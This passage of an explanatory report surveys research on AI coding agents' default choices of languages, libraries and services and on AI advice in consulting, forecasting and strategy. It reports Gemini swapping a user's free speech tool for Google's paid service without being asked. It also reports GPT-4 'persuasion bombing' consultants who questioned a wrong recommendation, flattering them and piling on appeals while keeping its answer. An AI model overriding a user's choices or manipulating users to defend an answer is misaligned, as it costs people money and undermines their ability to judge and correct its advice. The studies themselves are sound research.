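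Developers can also be wrong to reject a suggestion. The reasons in the table come from what developers wrote, and someone attached to their own code may describe a real fault as intentional. Over the 25 months of the CodeRabbit data, the share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among the rejections, invalid suggestions became less common, and conflicts with the developer's intentions or preferences became more common. As AI reviewers make fewer mistakes, more of the remaining disagreement may be about what the developer was trying to do, which often isn't clear from the code alone.

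### What later developers inherit

If programmers accept suggestions too readily, their code may be harder for the next person to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in two stages with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, 39 of them with AI and 37 without. In the second, another 75 people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

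| Result of the second stage | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from unassisted code | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average code quality (scale of 1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average rating of own productivity (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the two kinds of code were equally easy to work with. Completion times varied widely, partly because many participants had to learn unfamiliar tools and disagreed about how much polishing the task required. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. A slowdown of more than about a fifth of the control group's 173 minutes is therefore unlikely,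 but the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

The random assignment also applied only to the second stage. In the first, the AI users were those who had said they preferred working with it, so their code may have differed for reasons unrelated to the tools. They finished in 31% less time at the median, which might also be due to differences between the people rather than to the AI.

The code quality measure has its own limits. It comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and it averages the quality of individual files, so it barely reflects whether a program contains more code than it needs. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines in the first stage, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and still received the second-highest quality score. Such an average could miss the growth that Jiang and colleagues observed in their agents' code.

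The experiment also took place in late 2024, when most participants in the AI group used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. It therefore provides little evidence about code that a 2026 agent writes largely by itself.

Evidence from real projects is less encouraging. Borg and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which He and colleagues used data from 806 GitHub projects to estimate the effect of adopting Cursor. Development sped up considerably, but the code became more complex and triggered many more warnings from automated quality checks. Projects chose whether to adopt the tool, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The study also measured speed partly by lines added, which would count an agent's unnecessary edits as progress.

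The two results may be compatible, because the trial followed one small feature through a single handover, while problems in a real project can build up over many changes. Code could be just as easy to understand line by line and still become harder to maintain because there is more of it.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and also found both improvements and new risks. The results depended partly on how people worded their prompts, how clearly they specified the task and how much expertise they had. Expertise also mattered in a secondary analysis of the trial. Code quality after the second stage was about 0.10 points higher when the first developer was a habitual AI user working with AI, and 0.16 points higher when the first developer was an advanced Java programmer instead of a beginner.

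## Convergence on the same languages, libraries and services

A request such as "add payments to the shop" leaves most of the technical choices open, including the programming language, the libraries (packages of ready-made code for common jobs) and any outside services, such as a payment company. A coding agent makes whichever choices the request doesn't specify, then installs the packages, connects the service and writes the rest of the code around them. These choices can be hard to reverse, since replacing a database, for example, may mean rewriting much of the program. If thousands of developers leave the same choice to similar models, their projects can converge even though none of the developers compared the options.

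On GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Many of these drafts will have extended projects whose tools were already chosen, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose the tools.

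### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which libraries and languages eight models use when the prompt leaves the choice to them. An earlier version, *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Syme and colleagues, 2025), lists the models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (first released in November 2022), DeepSeek LLM 67B (November 2023), Mistral 7B (May 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 3.2 3B (September 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku (October 2024) and Qwen2.5 Coder 32B (November 2024).

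On standard test problems that programmers could solve in any language, the models used Python 90% to 97% of the time. That does little harm in a short exercise, but the researchers also asked the models for the initial code for five projects, including a low-latency trading platform and a web server for large numbers of simultaneous requests. They considered Python a poor choice for all five because it runs slowly. Each model answered each request 100 times, and Python was still the most-used language in 58% of cases. No model ever used Rust, although the researchers named it as a better choice than Python for four of the five projects.

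The 58% is probably a share of the 40 combinations of model and project, since 23 out of 40 is 58%. If so, it isn't the share of programs written in Python, though later papers sometimes imply that it is.

The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects. In 83% of the project tasks, the language they used contradicted their ranking. Since the models can recommend other languages when asked, missing information about the alternatives doesn't explain their choice. Python may still have been a reasonable start for some users, since the prompts asked only for initial code and a beginner may know only Python.

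The models also favoured well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical work. They sometimes used a library when the problem didn't require it and the reference solution didn't use it. The highest rate the researchers found for this was 45% of cases. In the 2025 version, the prompt told the models to use at least one external library, which may have encouraged unnecessary ones.

### Choosing a provider

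Some choices commit a project to a particular company. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write Python code for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition, without naming a provider. Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo), and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V2.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen-Plus. The researchers measured how concentrated the choices were with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality:

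G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n × Σxᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers, listed from least to most used, and xᵢ is how often a model used provider i. The index is 0 if a model uses all providers equally, and it approaches 1 if the model nearly always uses the same one of many. The median was 0.80. With ten providers, a model would have an index of 0.80 if it used one provider 90% of the time and split the rest equally among the other nine, or if it used two providers half the time each.

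Google and Amazon were the favourites for more purposes than any other company. Almost 79% of the code for speech recognition used Google's services, and 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's did. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google, so AI companies favouring their own products can't generally explain the pattern. The models may have learnt from code in which programmers had mostly chosen Google. The Gini index measures only concentration, so it can't distinguish a preference learnt from that code from a bias that the models add.

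Models also sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 Turbo just fixed the fault. Gemini's change was almost the opposite of sycophancy, because it overrode a preference that was clear from the user's code. In their larger test, which covered tasks such as debugging and adding features, Zhang and colleagues found more replacements that nobody had requested. A user who missed such a change could end up paying for a service they hadn't chosen.

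### What Claude Code installs

The models in these two studies are now old, and most of the prompts asked for a single piece of code. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code, a coding agent, inside small starter projects in February 2026. They gave it requests such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", never naming a tool, and ran every request three times with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Of the 2,430 runs, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5.

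| Task | Most common choice, three models, February | Most common choice, Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Taking payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Adding ready-made buttons and menus | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Keeping temporary copies of data for speed | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Logging users in | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
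| Switching features on and off | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

In the February test, the agent chose the same tool in all three runs of a request 73% of the time, so two developers with similar projects would often get the same one. With Fable 5, the most common choice depended on the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories. The fall in shadcn/ui's share reflects this, since Fable chose it every time in one web project and a rival, Mantine, every time in another.

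Some of the percentages come from few runs, such as Stripe's 100%, which is based on 21 choices. All the models tested come from one company, and in February Claude Code itself identified the tool in each reply. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agent favours a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. Amplifying also sells private tests to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits if those companies believe that agents control access to customers.

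In February, custom code made up 12% of all choices, more than any single product, though it was an option in 12 categories while most products competed in only one. On the same requests, its share rose from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to 20.5% with Opus 4.8 and 21.4% with Fable 5. Fable wrote its own system for storing temporary data in more than half of cases, while Sonnet never did.

One of Fable's replies gives a possible reason: it wrote its own login system because Supabase, a commercial alternative, needed an account and access keys that only the user could create. If that explanation is accurate, an agent may favour whatever it can finish without help, even when a product would serve the project better later. Fable's replies did include the name of a replacement product for about a third of its custom solutions, including Redis for all 16 of its hand-written systems for temporary data.

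In *how ai coding agents choose your stack*, Ong attributes agents' choices to their training data, the project's environment, the influence of vendors and the user's settings. He argues that the standing instructions companies give their agents are largely neutral about tools.

### The popularity loop

Many programmers fear that such preferences reinforce themselves. In the proposed loop, models write better code in popular languages because they were trained on more of it, so developers choose those languages to get better help. The code those developers publish then trains the next models. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested whether models write better code in popular languages. Five models each had one try at 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website that marks programming exercises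 automatically, in nine languages. The table shows the success rates of two of the models alongside each language's place in the TIOBE index, a monthly popularity ranking.

| Language | TIOBE rank, June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| C++ | 2 | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| C | 3 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Java | 4 | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| JavaScript | 6 | 75.7% | 64.5% |
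| Go | 7 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| Rust | 13 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
| Racket | Not ranked | 20.8% | 17.1% |

The other three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Turbo, also did far worse in Erlang and Racket than in the popular languages. Success doesn't fall steadily with popularity, though. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go than in C, which ranks four places higher. Gu and colleagues report an average gap of 44.8 points between the first five languages and the last four for DeepSeek-V3, but the gap calculated from their own success rates is 28. Nearly all of that gap comes from Erlang and Racket. Go and Rust trailed the popular languages by only 2 points with DeepSeek-V3 and by 15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a strong model to handle a language well, the language may therefore need a reasonable amount of public code but not have to be among the most popular.

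The lowest scores may also exaggerate the models' weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the problems in Erlang, not even the 765 easy ones, and nearly all its answers failed before they could run. A program had removed comments and explanations from the answers before submitting them, and small formatting errors at that stage could have broken otherwise correct code.

The researchers found a similar gap for frameworks, which provide the basic structure of an application. They had agents build 17 applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, and the experimenter only passed error messages back to them. Popular combinations usually worked within one to three attempts, while the least common often took more than five or never worked. On a separate set of harder tasks, such as building a distributed database,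 agents needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools and often five to ten with niche tools.

These results show that the models did better with some technologies than others, but not that developers changed their choices as a result, or that any such change made later models' performance more uneven. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular technologies already had, such as larger communities and more libraries.

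Even if every step of the loop works, its effect could be small. Suppose that each extra point of AI success raises a language's share of new projects by *a* points, and that each extra point of share later adds *b* points of success. An initial advantage then grows by a factor of

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the advantage ends up 25% larger and stops growing. If ab is 1 or more, it keeps growing until something else limits it. Nobody has measured either number, but *b* probably shrinks as success rates approach 100%, because there is little left to gain from more training data.

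### TypeScript overtakes Python

In August 2025 TypeScript became the language with the most monthly contributors on GitHub. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can state the type of data each part of a program uses, so that software can check for mismatches. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* presents this as a sign that AI is changing which technologies developers choose. GitHub sells Copilot, an AI coding tool, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

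The number of TypeScript contributors rose 66% in a year to 2.636 million, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"*. TypeScript led Python, which was also growing strongly, by only about 42,000 contributors, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025). Popular web frameworks such as Next.js had made TypeScript their default, so many developers would have started using it even without AI.

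TypeScript's rise also fits poorly with a loop based on popularity, because Python and JavaScript had more contributors until then. TypeScript may have risen partly because it suits AI-written code. InfoQ cites a 2025 study in which 94% of the compilation errors in models' code were the kind that type checks catch. Developers who pick TypeScript for this reason are responding to AI, but they are choosing it for a useful feature and not just because it is popular. TypeScript also benefits from its similarity to JavaScript, which is common in models' training data. A language without that kind of similarity would have a harder time, and TypeScript's lead architect, Anders Hejlsberg, argues that new languages are at a disadvantage.

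Some smaller languages are still growing. The number of contributors to Typst, a language for formatting documents, more than doubled in GitHub's 2025 figures, though from a much smaller base. Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the top ten of the TIOBE index was largely stable, while Julia, a language for scientific computing, returned to the top 20. Rust, which the models tested by Twist and colleagues never chose for the five projects, also became more popular. These languages might have grown faster without AI, so the figures don't rule out a feedback loop.

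The tests of Claude Code also show newer products displacing established ones. When a Next.js project needed a tool for working with its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, 79% of the time. Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, released in 2022. This suggests that models don't simply favour the tool with the most existing code, since Prisma should then have kept its lead for longer. A new model can change the default quickly, but many projects may then switch to the same new tool together.

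### When the developer chooses something unfamiliar

In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that agents work well with new and private tools in his own work, though he had expected them to push developers towards well-established technology. When he has only just written a tool, he tells the agent to read its help pages first and gets excellent results. In existing projects that use private or very new libraries, he finds that agents learn the patterns from the surrounding code, then test and correct their work.

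Willison's account is one experienced programmer's report, without a measured comparison. It doesn't contradict the LeetCode results, because the models in that test had one attempt, no documentation and no chance to run their code. In the framework tests, the agents saw their errors, which is closer to how Willison works, and they still had more trouble with unpopular tools. However, those agents received no documentation or existing code to learn from, and they ran on 2025 models. Nobody has repeated the comparison with current agents that can read the documentation, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

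Willison treats which tools a model recommends as a separate question. Documentation helps once someone has decided to use a tool, but a developer who just asks for "a database" may never hear of the alternatives. He also notes that several projects have begun publishing official instructions for agents. The makers of a new tool can therefore make it easier to use, though they still have to get developers or models to choose it.

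### Common tools and common flaws

For a single project, the popular choice is often a good one. The manager of the online shop can more easily hire people who know a common framework, and other users have probably found and reported many of its faults. A well-known payment company is also safer than an obscure one if a failed sale would seriously hurt the shop. This convergence differs from that of story ideas or slogans because a shop gains nothing from an original payment system.

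When many projects use the same library, they are more likely to fail together. Suppose that 1,000 shops use payment libraries, and that each library has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in any year. If all the shops use the same library, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have a problem. If they divide equally among ten, there is about a 10% chance that at least 100 do. The average is ten shops a year either way, but the largest failure is more likely with a single library. If that library's popularity helps people find faults early and halves the risk, the average falls to five shops, but a serious flaw would still affect all 1,000.

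New tools need users in order to attract contributors and produce public examples, and both are harder when AI assistants rarely choose those tools by default. Twist and colleagues warn that this could make newer open-source projects hard to discover, and Zhang and colleagues warn of monopolies among service providers. Neither study measured what happened to the neglected tools or to prices. Drizzle's success with recent Claude models suggests that a product that is already fairly well known can overcome this barrier.

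The move towards custom code may not reduce these risks, even though fewer projects would depend on the same product. One model tends to give similar answers to the same request, so the login systems it writes from scratch may share mistakes as well. When a popular library has a security flaw, its maintainers can publish one correction for everyone to install. If an agent has written the same flaw into 1,000 separate shops, each shop has to find and fix its own copy.

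## Effects on business analysis, forecasting and strategy

A poor business strategy is hard to detect because the company never sees how it would have done with a different one. Researchers who study business advice therefore often use invented cases with agreed answers, or forecasts that can be checked within weeks.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 758 BCG consultants, most of them early in their careers. About half developed a new shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ranged from first ideas to a press release. The others advised the head of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in.

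Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to use it. Everyone had first done a similar task without AI. Participants had good reason to try, because honest participation counted towards their annual bonuses and the researchers told supervisors which participants were in the top 20%.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
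|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Clothing brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Clothing brands: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Clothing brands: coherence (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised the quality of answers by 32% on average. BCG's own 2023 account gives 40%, so older reports often quote that figure. Graders with experience of shoe design, who didn't know which answers involved AI, found gains of 36% to 39% across all 18 questions. But when such graders rated only the creativity of each individual shoe idea, the gain was 12% to 14%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have improved the analysis and writing more than the ideas.

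Weaker consultants appeared to gain the most from AI. Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next whatever tools they have. Scores on the first task predicted later scores only weakly, which would make the regression larger.

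### A case chosen to defeat the model

The clothing case came with a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything a consultant needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand from the one the figures suggested. The researchers tested and revised the case until GPT-4, given the instructions and files, reached the wrong conclusion.

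The share of consultants who recommended the wrong brand was 15.5% without GPT-4 and about 35% with it. The paper's abstract gives this as AI users being 19% less likely to be correct, but the difference is 19 percentage points. In relative terms, the share who were correct fell by about 23%, which is the figure BCG uses.

The researchers picked a case that would defeat the model, so the result measures how much a wrong answer reduced accuracy, not how often GPT-4 gave consultants wrong answers. Unaided consultants solved the case 84.5% of the time, so correct advice could have raised their accuracy by at most 15.5 points, while wrong advice lowered it by 19. If other cases had similar effects, the calculation used earlier for the reasoning puzzles implies that an AI would have to be right on at least 55% of them before access to it made consultants more accurate. That is a low threshold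 for routine analysis, but a firm can't easily tell in advance which cases will contain a misleading spreadsheet.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier", because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The frontier also shifts as models change. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. A current model might well connect the interviews to the spreadsheet, and consultants who followed it would then benefit.

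Graders also scored how clear and coherent the recommendations were, without knowing which brand was correct. Recommendations written with AI scored higher whether they were right or wrong. The paper's estimates imply that wrong recommendations written with AI averaged roughly 7 points, while correct ones written without it averaged just under 6. A senior colleague who judged drafts by how well they were argued would therefore often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a correct one written without it.

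The trained group did worst, even though the training included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying on it heavily for such problems. BCG suggests the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, though (p = 0.08). Trained consultants also finished about five minutes sooner than untrained ones, which might mean they checked less.

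BCG also reports that GPT-4 reduced the diversity of the shoe ideas by 41%, and that people added little variety when they edited its output. The journal article doesn't analyse variety, and such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure the distance between ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer's average across 19 studies, about a third of a standard deviation, is a better guide to what other groups should expect.

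Consultants had little incentive to add variety. According to BCG, for each extra 10% that a final answer departed from GPT-4's draft, its quality ranking was about 17 percentile points lower. People may have rewritten more when the draft was poor, which could explain the correlation. But anyone who noticed the pattern would have kept the draft, even if the company wanted a wide choice of shoes.

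### When consultants pushed back

Some of the consultants working on the clothing case did question GPT-4. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a follow-up by several of the same researchers, who analysed the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to check its recommendation. They found that it tended to defend its answer in three stages:

1. It added statistics and other information that supported the original recommendation.
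2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough and open, but kept its conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it combined more kinds of appeal, stressing its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Following Aristotle, they sorted the tactics into appeals to the speaker's credibility, to logic and to emotion. For example, they classed displaying detailed calculations as an appeal to credibility, and telling a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" as an appeal to emotion.

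The 4,339 prompts that Walsh reports probably came from all 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the clothing case, at about 18 each. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants in the study. If the prompts came only from the 72 who tried to check the answer, each would have sent about 60 in a task that people with AI finished in around half an hour. If they came from all 244, the 72 were only 30% of those with access to the model.

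It's hard to tell which of these replies were manipulative. A good human analyst would also give calculations and reasons when a consultant asked how they reached an answer, and an apology may be ordinary politeness. Nearly every reply that defends the original answer will appeal to logic or credibility, so the categories cover sound defences as well as misleading ones. A comparison with a similar case that GPT-4 had solved correctly would show whether its arguments were different when it was wrong.

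Walsh also doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds after such a reply. Those who challenged the model may already have been the most sceptical, so comparing their final answers with other people's wouldn't isolate the effect of its arguments. A study of political persuasion gives better evidence that such tactics can work. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that, among nearly 77,000 people in Britain, large amounts of information were more persuasive than psychological tricks or personalisation, even when some of the information was false. If the same holds for business advice, the statistics added in the first stage are more persuasive than the apologies in the second.

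### Why some models give way and others don't

GPT-4's persistence seems to contradict the tests in which models abandoned correct answers as soon as a user doubted them. The models' age alone can't explain the difference, because Sharma and colleagues' tests from the same year also included a version of GPT-4.

Whether the model defends its answer or gives in may depend on how the user challenges it. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which prompts the model to argue further for its answer. Sharma and colleagues' challenges expressed doubt outright, and those in the T-shirt pricing study also suggested another price. A consultant who asks "Why that brand?" may therefore get a defence, while one who says "I think it should be the children's brand" may get agreement.

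The task may also affect how a model responds to a challenge. A model can replace a date or a price in a few words, but to change a recommendation that rests on a page of analysis, it has to reject most of what it has already written, and that text is part of the input for each new reply. The model's training also matters, since the two models in the pricing study responded very differently to similar challenges.

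These are untested guesses about why the studies differ, and the studies varied many things at once. Researchers could test these guesses directly by giving one model the same case many times and changing only whether the user asks for reasons, expresses doubt or names another brand.

A reply can also be sycophantic in tone while keeping the original recommendation. Suppose the manager of the online shop points out that the model's 70-day plan ignores the Christmas rush. The model calls this an excellent point, adds a paragraph about seasonal demand and still recommends 70 days. The manager may feel that the objection has improved the plan, although the recommendation is the same. In the clothing case, replies that affirmed a consultant's criticism without acting on it could have had the same effect.

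### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, studied a forecast that anyone can check against the actual result. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Each person then privately forecast the price one month ahead, according to Çelebi (2025) in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Half discussed the question with their peers and half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could then revise their forecast.

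Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. People's confidence also rose with AI in the puzzle experiments.

The change in optimism is more informative than the change in accuracy. In an invented example, two groups each start with an average forecast of $130. One rises to $136 after consulting ChatGPT and the other falls to $128 after talking to peers. Which group does better depends on the share price a month later:

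| Actual price | Error of first average | Error after ChatGPT | Error after peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $5 | $11 | $3 |
| $140 | $10 | $4 | $12 |

Both rows have the same advice and revisions but opposite verdicts. Nvidia's price can easily move that far in a month for reasons nobody foresaw. Adding more participants doesn't solve this, because the same unexpected move affects every forecast of that share over that period. To show that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse in general, the researchers would need to test forecasts for many shares, including some that had fallen, over many months.

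Another difficulty is that nobody in the experiment reconsidered their forecast alone, so it's unclear how people would have revised their forecasts without any advice. Peer discussion is also a strong comparison for ChatGPT, because people in a discussion can pool several estimates, while everyone consulting ChatGPT hears from the same adviser. In a passage that ARPU quotes, the researchers say that pooling often moderated extreme views.

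Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers gave people a strong sense of assurance, with no sceptical colleague to question it. Sycophancy may also explain the result: if most executives were already hopeful about Nvidia and showed it in their questions, an agreeable model would have given them reasons to be more hopeful. The individual forecasts could help separate these explanations, because sycophancy should make hopeful executives more hopeful and doubtful ones more doubtful, whereas a general optimism in the model should raise both groups' forecasts.

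### How models extrapolate past returns

Research on the models' own forecasts supports the idea of a general optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the returns of ten unnamed shares over the previous 12 weeks and asked it to rank them by their likely return in the next week. They did this for 1,283 contests that human forecasters had entered on an online platform. They then estimated how much weight the forecasts gave to each past week, which in simplified form looks like this:

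forecast = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the return in the most recent week, r₂ the return in the week before, and so on. A positive b means that the forecaster expects a rise to be followed by another rise. GPT-4o gave positive weights to past returns, with the largest on the three most recent weeks. In fact, recent winners tended to fall back a little, so the shares it ranked higher tended to do worse.

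As an invented example, suppose a share has just risen 20%. A forecaster with b₁ = 0.1 adds two percentage points to next week's forecast. If the true value of b₁ is −0.05, the forecaster should have subtracted one point, so the forecast is three points too high. The error grows with the size of the recent rise, so a long climb like Nvidia's should produce a large error.

In another test, Chen and colleagues picked 500 combinations of a share and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the previous ten years of monthly returns and asked for an expected return and a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time.

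| | GPT-4o's forecast | Average of the past data | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |

GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow, containing the actual return only about 69% of the time, compared with 78% for ranges taken directly from the past data. The model was too optimistic about the typical month but underestimated how often a share would surge, with 19% of returns above the top of its range and 11% below the bottom.

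Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts for the American stock market as a whole, so the tendency to extrapolate isn't specific to OpenAI. People who use different assistants could therefore all get advice biased in the same direction. Human forecasters extrapolate too, which makes the advice less useful. The executives had probably already let Nvidia's past gains influence their first forecasts, and a second opinion with the same bias can't offset that error as an independent one might.

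This explanation has gaps. The general optimism is small, since an extra 0.6 percentage points a month would add less than a dollar to a $130 share, so most of the upward push would have to come from extrapolating Nvidia's own gains. Chen and colleagues also removed the shares' names, whereas the executives asked ChatGPT about an identified company, so it could repeat what commentators had written about Nvidia. And GPT-4o's forecasts were more pessimistic when it was given a chart of prices instead of returns. The executives had seen a price chart, so if they shared it with ChatGPT, its answers may have been less optimistic as a result.

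Chen and colleagues cite research in which GPT models successfully predicted daily share returns from news headlines, and other work in which the models summarised company disclosures very well. An assistant may therefore help an investor understand a company's report but still give poor advice about what a rising price chart means.

### The same strategy for every company

Many business questions are about what a company should do rather than what will happen. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options in each of seven common strategic dilemmas.

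The models mostly chose the same options. They preferred standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, long-term goals over short-term ones, and using technology to help workers rather than replace them. The Profit Elevator's *The Wrong Question* says they split on only one dilemma, whether to make more of an existing market or enter a new one. The researchers call the pattern "trendslop" because the favoured options match current management fashion.

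The researchers also varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. This is the most important part of the test because a long-term strategy may suit a rich conglomerate but ruin a start-up that will run out of money in three months. The added context changed some answers but didn't remove the preferences. Rewording the question or asking for the pros and cons first didn't remove them in many cases either, according to Fortune (2026).

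Fortune describes the study as 15,000 simulations across the seven models, but Winsome Marketing says that more than 15,000 trials tested different prompts on GPT-5 alone. If Winsome Marketing is right, the evidence that better prompts make little difference comes mainly from one model, and the others might respond differently.

The wording of the options probably explains some of the agreement. "Differentiation" sounds positive and "commoditisation" negative, but a supermarket that sells standard goods very cheaply can do extremely well. The models might choose commoditisation more often if it were called something like "lowest prices". Changing the order of the two options also affected the answers considerably, which suggests that some of the preferences were weak. A manager asking an open question would not normally give the model two labels to choose between.

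The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the researchers could show that the models agreed with each other but not that they were wrong. Business-school graduates given the same pairs of options might also choose differentiation and the long term nearly every time. A human comparison group would show whether the models narrow the range of advice that companies already get from consultants, who read much of the same management literature.

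### When rivals get the same advice

Advice that would be good for one company can be bad for a whole group of companies if they all follow it. Suppose ten similar online shops can each pursue either customers who will pay more for better service or customers who want the lowest price. The first group is worth $60 million a year in profit and the second $40 million, and the shops serving each group share its profit equally.

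| Shops offering better service | Shops offering the lowest price | Profit of each better-service shop | Profit of each lowest-price shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 8 | 2 | $7.5 million | $20 million |
| 9 | 1 | $6.7 million | $40 million |
| 10 | 0 | $6 million | – |

An assistant that considers each shop separately might advise all ten to offer better service, because that market is larger. If all ten do, each earns $6 million instead of the $10 million from a six-four split, and any one of them could then earn far more by ignoring the advice. The assistant described the market correctly, but its recommendation did not account for the nine other managers asking the same question.

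Some business advice remains valuable even when competitors get the same advice. If an assistant helps all ten shops cut their delivery costs, competition may force them to pass some of the saving on to customers, but the deliveries still cost less. Shared advice loses value mainly when the value of a choice depends on how few others make it, as with positioning a product, entering a market or buying an undervalued share.

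Businesses that choose the same broad option may still differ in their plans. Ten shops could all compete on service and remain quite different if one offered repairs, another expert advice and another delivery within the hour. Whether they would differ depends on how similar the assistants' detailed suggestions are. Different models gave heavily overlapping answers to the open-ended requests discussed earlier, which is some reason for concern, but Romasanta and colleagues' study can't settle the question because it used choices between two options.

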